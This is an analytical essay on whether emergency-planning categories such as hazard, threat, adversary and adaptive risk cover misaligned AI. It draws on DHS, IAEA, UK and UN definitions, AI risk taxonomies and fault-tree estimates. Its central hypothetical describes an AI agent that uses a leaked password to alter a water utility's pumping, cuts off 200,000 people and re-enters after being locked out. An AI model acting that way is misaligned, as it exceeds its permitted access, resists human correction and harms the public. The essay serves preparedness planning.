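# Misaligned AI and the division between hazards and threats in emergency planning

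## How emergency planning separates hazards from threats

Emergency planning, called emergency management in the United States, is the work that governments, utilities and emergency services do before, during and after floods, epidemics, industrial accidents and attacks. Planners divide these dangers into hazards, which nobody directs at anyone, such as a flood or an equipment failure, and threats, which someone, normally a human adversary, directs at a target. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, is hard to classify this way because it acts purposefully but no human directs the harm.

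*Principles of Emergency Management* (2007), from the International Association of Emergency Managers, defines emergency management as a framework in which communities "reduce vulnerability to hazards and cope with disasters". Ali Asgary, a professor of disaster and emergency management, lists its four phases in York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards*: mitigation or prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. For a town on a river, mitigation might mean a flood wall and preparedness an evacuation drill. Response is getting people out when the water comes, and recovery is the months of repair and compensation.

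*National Preparedness Goal*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides preparedness into five mission areas (prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery) and reserves "prevention" for stopping acts of terrorism. In a document also titled *National Preparedness Goal*, the government of Sagadahoc County, Maine, describes the other four as "all-hazards by design". In these terms, planners mitigate a flood and prevent a bomb plot, so the basic vocabulary already separates hazards from threats.

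A risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it plans for, with estimates of their likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. For each, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its likelihood and impact from one to five. They estimate the likelihood of non-malicious risks over the next five years and of malicious risks over the next two, because malicious threats can change much faster. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Officials use a separate method to assess chronic risks, such as climate change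 and the evolving impact of AI.

The second document is the emergency plan. An all-hazards plan prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause. For example, a town that has to shelter ten thousand people needs beds and buses whether a flood or a chemical leak forced them from their homes. FEMA's *State and Local Guide (SLG) 101* encouraged local officials to cover every hazard in their area in one plan instead of keeping a separate plan for each. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021) described the usual structure, a base plan with annexes.

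### From civil defence to homeland security

Planning for hazards and planning for threats began separately. FEMA traces federal disaster relief to 1803, when Congress suspended bond payments for merchants in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, after a fire destroyed much of the seaport. Such relief came after the event and case by case. Civil defence, which meant protecting the population against enemy attack, grew out of the Cold War. By the 1950s the government had a Federal Civil Defense Administration to prepare for nuclear war, while a patchwork of state and federal bodies still handled natural disasters. The trade publication FireRescue1 counts more than 100 federal disaster programmes created between 1950 and 1978.

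President Jimmy Carter combined civil defence and disaster relief in 1979. He established FEMA that April, and in July *Executive Order 12148* (Office of the Federal Register, 1979) transferred to it the Defense Department's civil defence agency, the housing department's disaster relief agency and a preparedness agency from the General Services Administration. The order defined a civil emergency broadly, as "any accidental, natural, man-caused, or wartime emergency" that causes or may cause substantial harm. But the merger was incomplete. Carter kept civil defence policy under the oversight of the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council to keep it consistent with nuclear strategy, and made no such arrangement for floods or earthquakes.

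After the attacks of September 2001, emergency planning shifted towards threats. Under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, FEMA joined 21 other organisations in the new Department of Homeland Security. In *Escaping the Security Trap*, Campbell and Louis-Charles argue that a state security framework has constrained American emergency management for nearly 75 years, and that it puts continuity of government and protecting infrastructure ahead of human welfare. Their complaint is more about priorities than categories, but it is a fair reminder that fear of attack has done much to shape the institutions that also deal with storms.

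The clearest statement of the modern categories is the Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), which officials prepared to support a presidential directive on national preparedness. They chose 23 events that could test the whole country and put them in three classes:

| Class | Events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 9 | Earthquake, flood, pandemic influenza |
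| Technological or accidental | 4 | Dam failure, chemical spill, reactor accident |
| Adversarial or human-caused | 10 | Armed assault, nuclear terrorism, cyber attack on infrastructure |

The officials sorted the events by cause rather than by damage. Contaminated food appears twice, once as an accident in which something like *Salmonella* gets into the supply and once as a terrorist attack. The descriptions of eight of the ten adversarial events open with the words "a hostile non-state actor". The descriptions of the other two, both cyber attacks, give the damage but name no attacker.

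The US government has since turned against the common plan but kept the categories. In The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, an executive order of March 2025, President Donald Trump told officials to "move away from an all-hazards approach" and to develop a National Risk Register of "natural and malign risks". Read literally, that phrase leaves out accidents, the middle category, although this may only be loose drafting. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June 2026, set the goal that "no adversary or hazard" should be able to hold America at risk. In late September, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services". Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, reported that the change could upend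 the agency's work. But in Britain, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) keeps an all-hazards approach and sorts risks into malicious threats and non-malicious risks, which include both accidents and natural hazards.

### Why planners keep the two apart

A flood does not change in response to a flood wall, whereas an attacker who sees a higher wall looks for a way round it. If a town raises its flood wall by a metre, the next storm is as likely as before and the water arrives from the same side. Engineers can therefore use past river levels to work out how often water would top the new wall, and compare the damage avoided with the cost of building it.

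According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), analysts of natural hazards typically have large historical datasets, some understanding of the physics and decades of practice in checking their models. Analysts of terrorism have almost no record of the rarest attacks, and the frequency of attack changes as terrorists watch the defences and adjust. The review adds that analysts will overrate a new defence if they forget that attackers can switch targets, and underrate it if they forget that it may deter attackers altogether. Zhuang and Bier (2007) opened a paper on dividing money between protection against terrorism and protection against natural disasters with the 9/11 Commission's finding that "the terrorists analyze defenses".

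Officials put attackers in a separate category but did not model the behaviour that makes them different. In its 2011 assessment, the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that its method left out how terrorists change their tactics in response to changes in defence.

The amount of data separates hazards from threats less neatly than the contrast between floods and terrorists suggests, because data can be scarce for both. The National Research Council described the delta east of San Francisco, where some 1,800 kilometres of levees and channels, many of them very fragile, protect land below sea level. An earthquake could breach the levees, let in salt water and close the intakes for an aqueduct that carries 60 percent of the Los Angeles region's fresh water, possibly for nine months. Analysts have no adequate record to work from because nothing like this has happened before, and the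 Council judged that the problem shares many features with counterterrorism. Unlike an earthquake, however, an adversary can react to the defender by looking for the weakest levee. This ability to react distinguishes threats from hazards and is the feature that matters most for AI.

### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in computer systems or the world with little supervision. Developers train an agent rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Training adjusts the agent repeatedly so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely, and the result can differ from what the developers intended. For example, an agent trained to keep the number of fault reports low may learn to repair faults, or it may learn to switch off the reporting, which scores just as well. An agent that learns to switch off the reporting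 is misaligned. Saying that an agent has a "goal" means only that it selects actions that bring some outcome closer and tries another method when one is blocked. Planners do not need to settle whether it wants anything in the way a person does.

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain, correct or stop an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, applies the term to failures of human oversight over autonomous, general-purpose AI that lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Misalignment can occur without loss of control, and vice versa. If an operator notices an AI agent switching off fault reports and shuts it down within a minute, the agent was misaligned but people kept control of it. Both differ from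 misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm. Misuse is in principle easy for planners to classify, because the adversary is a person using AI as a weapon.

In the RAND study, Somani and colleagues introduce loss of control as a kind of "unintended failure", which is how people talk about accidents. But the warning signs they list are deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, which is closer to how people talk about an opponent.

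Asgary thinks the existing categories may not be enough. In the York University article, he divides AI hazards into intentional and unintentional ones, then proposes an additional class for AI overtaking human control, which could happen either way. The suggestion is reasonable, but a single incident could belong to both the new class and one of the old ones, because he defines the new class by what happens, the loss of human control, while the old ones depend on whether anyone meant harm.

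### A water utility with no attacker

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A manufacturing firm uses an AI agent to schedule production and buy power and water, and has asked it to keep costs down and meet deadlines. During training, however, the agent acquired an unintended goal of keeping the production line running whatever happens elsewhere. In a dry week, the local water utility lowers the pressure for industrial customers. The agent finds a password that a maintenance contractor left in a shared folder, enters the utility's control system and changes the pumping schedule in the factory's favour. Pumps trip, a treatment works shuts down, and 200,000 people lose their water. The utility's engineers restore the schedule and cancel the password, but within an hour the agent changes the schedule again through a second account.

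Nobody at the firm ordered or wanted this, and no outsider took over the agent. The software did not crash or enter a wrong number by mistake.

The cause of an outage hardly matters at first to the people without water. The UK government warns in its guide that schools, hospitals and care homes struggle to function without water and may depend on tankers or bottled supplies. If an outage reaches hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks, it may overwhelm the standard response, and officials may have to consider evacuation. The 2026 register has separate entries for failure of water infrastructure, whose impact rating officials have raised to catastrophic, and for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, which is new. A planner classifying the AI agent would have to choose between these entries or write a third.

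The incident fits neither category well. A burst main doesn't react to being repaired, but the agent undid the engineers' repair. But the police have no hostile group to infiltrate or arrest, and the prospect of punishment might deter a human intruder but may not deter the agent. Small changes to the story would make the incident easy to classify. Most people would call it an accident if the agent had entered one wrong figure and stopped, and an attack if a competitor's employee had instructed it to cut off the town.

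### Three claims to keep apart

The argument that emergency planning has no place for such a case contains three claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

The first claim is that official terms such as "adversary", "malicious" and "technological hazard" do not cover misaligned AI. Reading the official definitions can settle most of this question. If the terms for accidents are broad enough to include any machine failure, the claim is wrong, even if the label seems odd.

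The second claim is that the methods do not work on a misaligned AI agent. A planner might classify the agent as an accident risk without breaking any rule and still get a useless estimate, because the method for accidents assumes that a fault does not react to attempts to repair it. Conversely, techniques for human attackers might work tolerably well on the agent even though no definition of an attacker covers it.

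The third claim is that the misfit leads governments to leave the case unplanned. It needs the most evidence, because a defender has to show both that the plans are missing and that the categories are the reason. A missing entry in a register is weak evidence of either. The Cabinet Office accepts in *About the National Risk Register* that no assessment can identify every risk, and it describes generic capabilities for use whatever the cause, so a case without an entry may still have some preparation behind it. Governments also omit dangers that fit their categories. The Department of Homeland Security left electric grid failure, clearly a technological accident, out of its 2011 list and noted it for possible inclusion later.

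A failure to plan for misaligned AI could also have other causes. Somani and colleagues found no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Either gap could delay a plan under any system of categories. The White House wants risk assessments to be realistic and to avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An official who regards a runaway AI agent as speculative will leave it out whether it counts as a hazard, a threat or something new. Supporting the third claim would require evidence that officials took the danger seriously but failed to plan for it because they could not decide which category it belonged in.

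## Whether a misaligned AI system meets the official definitions

The claim that official terms do not cover misaligned AI is the easiest of the three to check, because governments publish their glossaries. The most useful American one is the *DHS Risk Lexicon*, in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2010) defined 123 terms so that its agencies would use them consistently. A working group gathered competing definitions from across the department, merged them, and compared the results with other glossaries, including Canadian, Australian and international ones. The Lexicon has no legal force, and DHS warned that statutes and regulations may define the same words differently. But officials still use it. FEMA's training page *Definitions* repeats the 2010 definition of "threat", and *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, takes "adversary" from the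 Lexicon.

### The American definitions, clause by clause

The factory's AI agent entered a water utility's control system to keep a production line running, and changed the pumping schedule again after engineers restored it. The agent fits some of the Lexicon's terms but not others.

| Term | What the definition covers | Does the agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A "natural or man-made source or cause of harm" that is not directed at anything | Partly: it is a man-made source of harm, but it singled out the utility |
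| Accidental hazard | A source of harm that arises from "negligence, error, or unintended failure" | Yes, if the agent itself is the source of harm |
| Intentional hazard | A source of harm that arises from "a deliberate action or a planned course of action" | Yes, if software can plan or act deliberately |
| Threat | Any "natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity, or action" that could do harm | Yes |
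| Adversary | An "individual, group, organization, or government" that does harm or intends to | No |
| Adaptive risk | Threats "intentionally caused by humans", who can change their behaviour in response to defences | No, although the agent adapts |
| Non-adaptive risk | Threats from natural and technological hazards, whose causes "do not change in reaction to measures taken" | Yes by origin, no by behaviour |
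| Intent | "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective" | Disputed |
| Incident | A harmful occurrence with "either human action or natural phenomena" as its cause | Only through the people who built and ran the agent |

The DHS Lexicon uses "threat" in two senses, a broad one that plainly includes the agent and a narrow one that may not. DHS defined the word broadly enough to cover natural occurrences such as hurricanes, but used it more narrowly in its notes on other terms. Under "hazard" it explained that a threat "is directed at an entity, asset, system, network, or geographic area", and under "adversary" that a threat has both intent and capability. A hurricane is not a threat in this narrower sense, because it has no intent and is not directed at anything.

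The agent looks more like a threat than a hazard if the test is direction. It picked out one control system among everything it could reach and went back to it when the engineers intervened. DHS does not require the target to be a person or the aim to be harm. However, "directed" could imply that somebody does the directing, and nobody directed this agent at the utility. The DHS note is too short to settle whether a threat needs somebody to direct it.

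The definition of "adversary" excludes the agent because it covers only individuals, groups, organisations and governments. It does not require intent, since DHS wrote that an adversary "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". An AI agent is probably not an "individual", because DHS used the wider word "entity" alongside "individual" when defining "threat" but left it out of "adversary". This may read too much into a glossary whose sample sentence for "adversary" is about al-Qaeda. The omission is more likely due to nobody thinking about software in 2010.

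The exclusion also affects other terms that DHS defined using "adversary", including "target", "attack path" and "deterrent". The most awkward case is "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a countermeasure by delaying, choosing a different target, adding resources or changing their method. After the engineers cancelled one password, the agent changed its method by coming back through a second account. Under the Lexicon, this was not threat shifting because the agent did not count as an adversary.

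The distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive risk, which DHS added in the 2010 edition, is a bigger problem. DHS's examples of adaptive risks are insider threats, civil disturbances, terrorism and transnational crime, all of which involve people who can react to what the defenders do. Non-adaptive risks come from natural hazards and from "technological hazards", a phrase the Lexicon leaves undefined. DHS therefore assumed that technology does not adapt. That was reasonable for dams and chemical tanks, but an official who follows the assumption today would put an AI agent in the same group as a dam, whose physical characteristics do not change in response to what engineers do. However, DHS wrote that each category "includes" its examples, so neither list is strictly closed, and an official could add AI agents to the adaptive group without contradicting the text.

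The DHS definition of "incident" gives only weak grounds for excluding the AI agent. Read literally, it allows only two causes, human action and nature, and the agent is neither. But DHS's examples of incidents include nuclear and aircraft accidents, many of which begin with a machine failing, and its entry on strategic risk describes accidents as a kind of "non-adversarial human actions". If a valve failure counts as human action because people made and maintained the valve, an AI agent's actions count too. Emergency managers would probably call 200,000 dry taps an incident in any case.

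These problems would be easy to fix. The Lexicon comes with a comment form for proposing changes, and the working group discusses substantive proposals at its next scheduled meeting. Replacing "humans" with "humans or AI systems" in the definition of adaptive risk would close the most important gap. If DHS also dropped the word "intentionally", it could make this change without taking a position on machine minds.

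### Person, entity or process

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has defined a threat both narrowly and broadly. CIPedia's *Threat*, a page in an online reference work on protecting critical infrastructure, reproduces five definitions from the agency's 2015 security glossary. One defines a threat as a person or group with "motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act". Another uses "an entity" instead of a person or group, and a third defines a threat as the potential cause of an unwanted incident. The agency's 2022 glossary has only the version with a person or group. In it, the IAEA adds that a threat is usually a postulated person or group, whereas an adversary is a real one who attempts something, and acknowledges that choosing between the two words may be difficult.

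The choice between "person" and "entity" matters more for a nuclear plant than for most places. Operators design and test a plant's physical protection against a "design basis threat", a description of the insiders and outsiders who might try to steal material or sabotage the site. An operator who follows the 2022 wording has no reason to include an AI agent that acts for nobody. Under the 2015 wording, the operator could at least consider including it, although the agent would still need motivation, intention and a malicious act to qualify. The IAEA's draft *Nuclear Security Glossary* (2020) is looser. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", without specifying who commits them. An agent that uses a contractor's password is acting without authorisation, so the only doubt is whether its act is intentional.

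British definitions depend on intent and malice rather than on whether the source is human. In a definition that CIPedia reproduces, the UK government describes a threat as "the intent and capacity" to cause loss of life or to damage human welfare, including the supply of essential services. This definition does not require a threat to come from a person. The national register divides all risks into malicious and non-malicious, so the agent must belong to one group or the other. Its goal was production and nobody wished the town harm, so it fits most naturally among the non-malicious risks. It is then grouped with floods and assessed over five years instead of the two years used for malicious risks, although AI systems change fast.

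Other governments disagree about whether a threat needs intent. CIPedia quotes an Australian definition under which a threat is "deliberate or has intent to do harm", and a South African one that covers criminal, terrorist and accidental acts. The definition that best fits an AI agent is from US-CERT, the American computer emergency team, which described a threat as a combination of a vulnerability, a threat actor, a potential for harm and a motive, but required the motive only "if the threat actor is a person or persons". Under that wording, a threat actor could be something other than a person and have no motive. CIPedia's editors remark that the definitions of "threat" and "hazard" are so similar that perhaps the terms need no distinguishing. That is a fair comment on the glossaries, but planners who estimate floods and attacks by different methods do need the distinction.

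Of the official definitions, the United Nations' is the easiest for a misaligned AI agent to meet. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, published by the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), defines a hazard as "a process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The definition includes no test of direction or intent. Technological hazards may originate from technological conditions, infrastructure failures or "specific human activities", and a runaway AI agent could qualify under any of those. The only large exclusion is armed conflict and similar unrest, which other bodies of law govern. UNDRR's examples of biological hazards include venomous wildlife, so something can pursue its own ends, as a snake does when it seeks food, and still count as a hazard rather than an adversary.

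UNDRR-ISC (2025) is a preliminary update of the detailed hazard list that UNDRR maintains with the International Science Council. It mixes the two kinds of danger more openly, listing human adversaries and structural failures together as technological hazards. These include dam failure, bridge collapse and water supply failure, but also malware, denial of service and the "advanced persistent threat", a cybersecurity term for a skilled, well-resourced adversary. According to the American standards body NIST, as quoted in CIPedia, such an adversary pursues its objectives repeatedly and adapts to defenders' efforts.

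The list has no entry for AI among its technological or societal hazards. The 2021 edition had separate entries for software misconfiguration and for outages, either of which might have covered a faulty AI agent. The update dropped both entries in a reorganisation and added entries for supply chain attacks and social engineering. The water utility's outage would still fall under water supply failure, whatever caused it.

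A poor fit with the official categories need not do much harm. UNDRR concedes that tsunamis "are difficult to categorize", because an undersea earthquake usually causes them but the wave does the damage. In the 2025 update, the compilers combined material from three geological entries into a single tsunami entry in the meteorological and hydrological group. Coastal towns build sea walls and run evacuation drills whichever group tsunamis are in. The comparison with AI is limited, because people who disagree about how to classify a tsunami still agree about how it behaves, while classifying an AI agent can involve assuming how it will behave.

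### Whether intent needs a mind

Most of the doubtful cases depend on intent. The DHS definition of an intentional hazard requires a deliberate action, and the IAEA and British definitions of a threat both mention intent directly. DHS defines intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". Emergency planners cannot determine whether an AI agent has states of mind, so it is more useful to ask whether they can plan without knowing.

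One answer is that intent has to mean a state of mind. The best argument for this starts with the DHS definition, which uses the words "state of mind", so counting behaviour alone would change the definition rather than interpret it. Counting behaviour alone would also include far too much. For example, a waterworks may have an automatic controller that restores the pressure to a set level whenever an engineer adjusts a valve by hand. The controller has an objective, in a minimal sense, and it counteracts human interference, but it would be silly to group it with saboteurs.

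Some tools for dealing with adversaries also work only on minds. DHS defines a deterrent as a measure that discourages an adversary "by instilling fear, doubt, or anxiety". Its examples include prison and massive nuclear retaliation, which do little to software, so a planner who groups the agent with terrorists may pay for deterrence that doesn't affect it. If officials describe the agent's actions as intentional, the firm that deployed it can also try to avoid blame by agreeing and presenting itself as another victim.

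The opposing answer is that goal-directed behaviour that adapts to obstacles is enough to meet the definitions. The best argument for it is that planners use intent to forecast what an adversary will do. DHS notes that in practice "adversary intent" often means the likelihood that an adversary will carry out a particular course of action. Analysts cannot observe terrorists' states of mind, so they infer intent from what terrorists write and do. In its own sample sentence, DHS treats the content of extremist websites as evidence of intent. Investigators could similarly infer an AI agent's intent from its logs. NIST's description of an advanced persistent threat is also mostly about conduct, and the factory's agent pursued its objective repeatedly and adapted to the people resisting it.

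The Lexicon's definition of game theory also fits the agent without any change of wording. DHS defines it as mathematics that models "interactions among agents", where each agent's success depends on the choices of others who are trying to maximise their own results. The definition does not mention people or minds. Its sample sentence shows that DHS had terrorists in mind, but it would apply equally well to a program that selects whichever action keeps a production line running.

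Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues try to make the behavioural view precise in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). They treat an agent as intending an outcome when that outcome is part of its reason for acting. Roughly, the test is whether the agent would still have had reason to act as it did if the outcome had already been guaranteed. If the factory's water had been guaranteed, the agent would have had no reason to change the pumping schedule, so it intended to secure the water. If the town had been certain to lose its supply anyway because of an unrelated fault, the agent would still have changed the schedule because the factory would still have needed water, so it did not intend the outage.

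On this test the agent has intent but no malice, and official definitions treat that combination differently. DHS's "intentional hazard" requires only a deliberate action, so the agent qualifies. It fits much less easily under the IAEA's "malicious act" or the British "intent and capacity" to cause loss of life or damage welfare. Human offenders can be in a similar position. A thief who strips copper cable from a railway wants money and has no interest in delaying trains, yet the police treat the delay as the result of a crime. Unlike the agent, the thief knows that stealing is wrong and can be expected to answer for it.

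The behavioural view is better for predicting and blocking what an AI agent will do next. The engineers at the utility need to expect the agent to try another way in, whether or not it is conscious. The objection about the pressure controller is a good one, but the controller repeats one response, whereas the agent found a new method when the old one stopped working. Planners could use that difference as the threshold. A government can use more than one definition, and it should keep the narrower reading for blame and for deterrence through fear, where state of mind still matters.

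### The case for calling it an accident

Many engineers would regard the debate about intent as a distraction, because they see a misaligned AI agent as a defective product and what happened at the water utility as an industrial accident with an unusual mechanism. Much in the definitions supports this view. DHS defines an "accidental hazard" by how the source of harm came about, and its phrase "negligence, error, or unintended failure" describes the human lapses in this case well. The developers trained an agent with a goal they did not intend, the firm ran it on a network from which it could reach other people's systems, and a contractor left a password in a shared folder.

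Calling the incident an accident also doesn't prevent anyone from taking the agent's behaviour seriously. If a tiger escapes from a zoo because a keeper left a gate open, the inquiry will call the escape an accident, but the search party will still expect the tiger to hide. The label also keeps attention on the people who could have prevented the incident. Nobody can prosecute the agent, but a developer can change a training method and a utility can remove old passwords.

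This is probably the strongest reading of the existing definitions, but it does not fully avoid the question of intent. DHS classifies a "source of harm" without explaining which link in a chain of causes is the source. The hazard is accidental if the source is the agent, but if the source is the altered pumping schedule, it came from something very like "a planned course of action". With human attackers, analysts usually resolve this by looking to the last party that made a choice, so when a terrorist walks through a gate that a careless guard left open, they classify the event as an attack. To apply the same rule to the agent, they would have to decide whether it made a choice.

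A second difficulty is that hazards labeled "accidental" tend to be treated as non-adaptive. The label describes a hazard's origin, not whether it reacts to defenders, yet the DHS Lexicon places technological hazards among the non-adaptive risks. A planner could classify a misaligned AI agent as an accidental hazard and still treat it as adaptive, but DHS has no term for that combination.

In the York University article, Asgary adds a class for AI overtaking human control, but a planner using it would still have to record the intent separately. Asgary also describes unintentional AI hazards as the product of human error or technological failure, and the agent at the utility already fits that description.

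### How classifications of AI risk handle the same case

Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people who study AI often sort its risks by intent into accidents and misuse. This is the same division that planners make between hazards and threats, and it has the same weakness. Misuse requires someone to misuse the system, so "accident" has to cover everything else, from a wrong figure in a spreadsheet to an agent that works its way back into a control system.

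David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, criticized the distinction between accident and misuse in a 2023 post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger's complaint is mainly about developers. "Accident" suggests a mishap nobody foresaw, but companies under competitive pressure may knowingly release a dangerous system. DHS's "accidental hazard" partly meets the objection because it includes negligence, but a firm that deploys agents it knows sometimes break into other systems is worse than careless. Chin mentions a taxonomy that sorts AI risks by accountability, and its category of "willful indifference" describes such a firm better. Neither term describes how the agent itself behaves, so Krueger's criticism, although right, does not help a planner decide what to expect from the agent.

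The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the word "malfunction" instead. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the report divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. Other malfunctions include fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice. Cyberattacks come under misuse, which covers cases where someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The factory's agent carried out what any security team would call an intrusion, but because nobody used the agent to do this, the intrusion would have to count as a malfunction.

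"Malfunction" is accurate from the developer's point of view but misleading from the utility's. Chin distinguishes between AI systems that are dangerous because they fail at something people want and those that are dangerous because they succeed at something people do not want. An AI system that gives bad medical advice is the first kind. The factory's agent was the second, and the better it did its job, the worse the outage became. Responders who hear "malfunction" may expect the system to stop working or behave erratically, which would leave them unprepared for one that works well.

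*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It treats the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI system itself as the adversary in misalignment. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing that it will. The paper separates these areas because they call for different countermeasures, and emergency planners separate floods from attacks for the same reason. Google DeepMind, which builds these systems, applies the word "adversary" to software, which the DHS definition does not allow.

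Another approach is to record the relevant facts about a risk separately instead of assigning it to a single category. The *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of risks collected from many published classifications, records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. It classifies a risk as intentional when the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and an AI system could meet this definition without having a mind. A risk can therefore be labeled both "AI" and "intentional", which DHS's definition of adaptive risk does not allow. The water utility case is still open to argument, because the agent presumably expected the factory to get more water, but whether it expected the pumps to trip depends on how much it could predict about them.

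Chin uses seven dimensions. The table compares two of Chin's risk types with the factory's agent.

| Dimension | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | The factory's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Variable | Disputed |
| Competency | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Variable | AI | AI |
| Polarity (one agent or several) | Single agent | Single agent | Single agent |
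| Linearity of the causal path | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Reach | Internalised | Internalised | Externalised, since the town had no part in the firm's activity |
| Order of the effect | First-order | First-order | First-order |

The scheme isolates the disagreement well, because six of the seven entries for the agent are easy to fill in and a planner can keep those while leaving the seventh open. Chin leaves it open too. Sudden loss of control, in which a superintelligent AI system takes over, does not require the system to act intentionally, only to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. Some of the other entries are questionable. It is odd to describe the reach of sudden loss of control as internalised, meaning that it mostly affects those directly involved, when Chin's own scenario ends in human extinction. Chin also describes cyber offence as misuse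 while allowing that AI agents could in theory conduct it with no human involvement, so some of the old overlap remains.

Chin writes of "risk pathway modeling" rather than "threat modeling", the usual name in cybersecurity for working out how an attack might unfold, because the usual term implies a threat actor and some AI risks do not clearly have one. Chin's historical precedent for sudden loss of control is nonetheless a conspiracy, the Chilean coup of 1973, in which officers plotted in secret to overthrow an elected government. For gradual loss of control, Chin picks an accident, the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to erase almost $1 trillion in market value in under half an hour.

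How officials fill in these dimensions affects how they respond, because Chin attaches different countermeasures to each entry. The list for intentional risks includes checking who customers are, detecting malicious use and strengthening cybersecurity. The list for unintentional risks is much shorter, consisting of better accountability and analysis of why an incident happened. Both come largely after the event, and neither would have removed the agent from the utility's control system. An official who also recorded the acting entity as an AI system would find further measures, including ways to make AI agents' activities visible to the people responsible for them. At the utility, such monitoring might have shown the engineers the second account before the agent used it.

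## How likelihood is estimated for hazards and threats, and what fails for AI

Planners also estimate likelihood differently depending on the category they choose. If they treat the factory's AI agent as an accident risk, they will look for records of similar accidents, but if they treat it as an attacker, they will ask intelligence analysts what it intends and what it can do. Neither method works well for the agent, although planners can still use parts of both.

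### Past frequency, or intent and capability

Analysts estimate the likelihood of natural hazards mostly by counting past events. In its Lexicon, DHS gives the example of severe Atlantic hurricanes, which occur on average four times a year. Counting works when the record is long and the causes of the events stay much the same. DHS warns that past frequency generally cannot give precise estimates for new or rare events, such as a catastrophic terrorist attack.

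For attacks, analysts multiply two probabilities. One is the chance that somebody attempts the attack, which they judge from the adversary's intent and capability. The other is the chance that the attempt succeeds, which depends on the defences. Multiplying the result by the expected damage gives a common formula for risk:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here "threat" means the probability of an attempt, and "vulnerability" means the probability that an attempt succeeds. The probability of an attempt is usually a degree of belief. Analysts can start with a rough probability and revise it as evidence arrives, which DHS calls Bayesian probability.

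### The DHS fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an outcome back to the events that could cause it. In DHS's example, a system suffers damage if a natural disaster strikes or an attack succeeds. A successful attack requires an attempt (probability 0.05), a failure by staff to stop it (0.1) and a failure of the security equipment (0.3). Multiplying the three gives the probability of a successful attack, 0.0015. The probability of a natural disaster is 0.2, so the system escapes damage with probability 0.8 × 0.9985, or 0.7988, and suffers it with probability 0.2012.

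Multiplying 0.1 by 0.3 is correct only if a staff failure makes an equipment failure no more likely. DHS states this assumption, and it may be reasonable for a burglar who slips past a sleeping guard and then meets an alarmed door. It is less reasonable when the same skill or stolen password defeats both barriers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that when an AI system defeats the first barrier, it also defeats the second nine times in ten.

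| Probability | DHS example | Illustration with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First barrier fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second barrier fails after the first has failed | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Success, given an attempt | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Attempt and success | 0.0015 | 0.0045 |
| Natural disaster | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Damage from either cause | 0.2012 | 0.2036 |

The chance that an attempt succeeds has tripled, but the overall chance of damage has risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because most of that chance comes from natural disasters. An official who saw only the bottom row would miss the change. This is one practical reason to follow the National Research Council's advice to DHS not to combine terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk.

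Testing each barrier separately would not reveal the problem either. The second barrier could still fail in 30 percent of tests, including 9 percent in which the first barrier also failed and 21 percent in which it held. Engineers would therefore record failure rates of 0.1 and 0.3 in both versions of the example. To find the dependence, they would have to test both barriers together against the same AI system. Until they do, a cautious planner can use 0.1 as the chance of success, since an attempt cannot succeed more often than the first barrier fails.

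The example also allows only one attempt, whereas the factory's agent came back after the engineers locked it out. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 26 percent with the DHS figures and 61 percent with the adapted ones. Both estimates are too high if every attempt fails for the same reason, and too low if the agent learns from each failure.

### What is missing when the source is an AI agent

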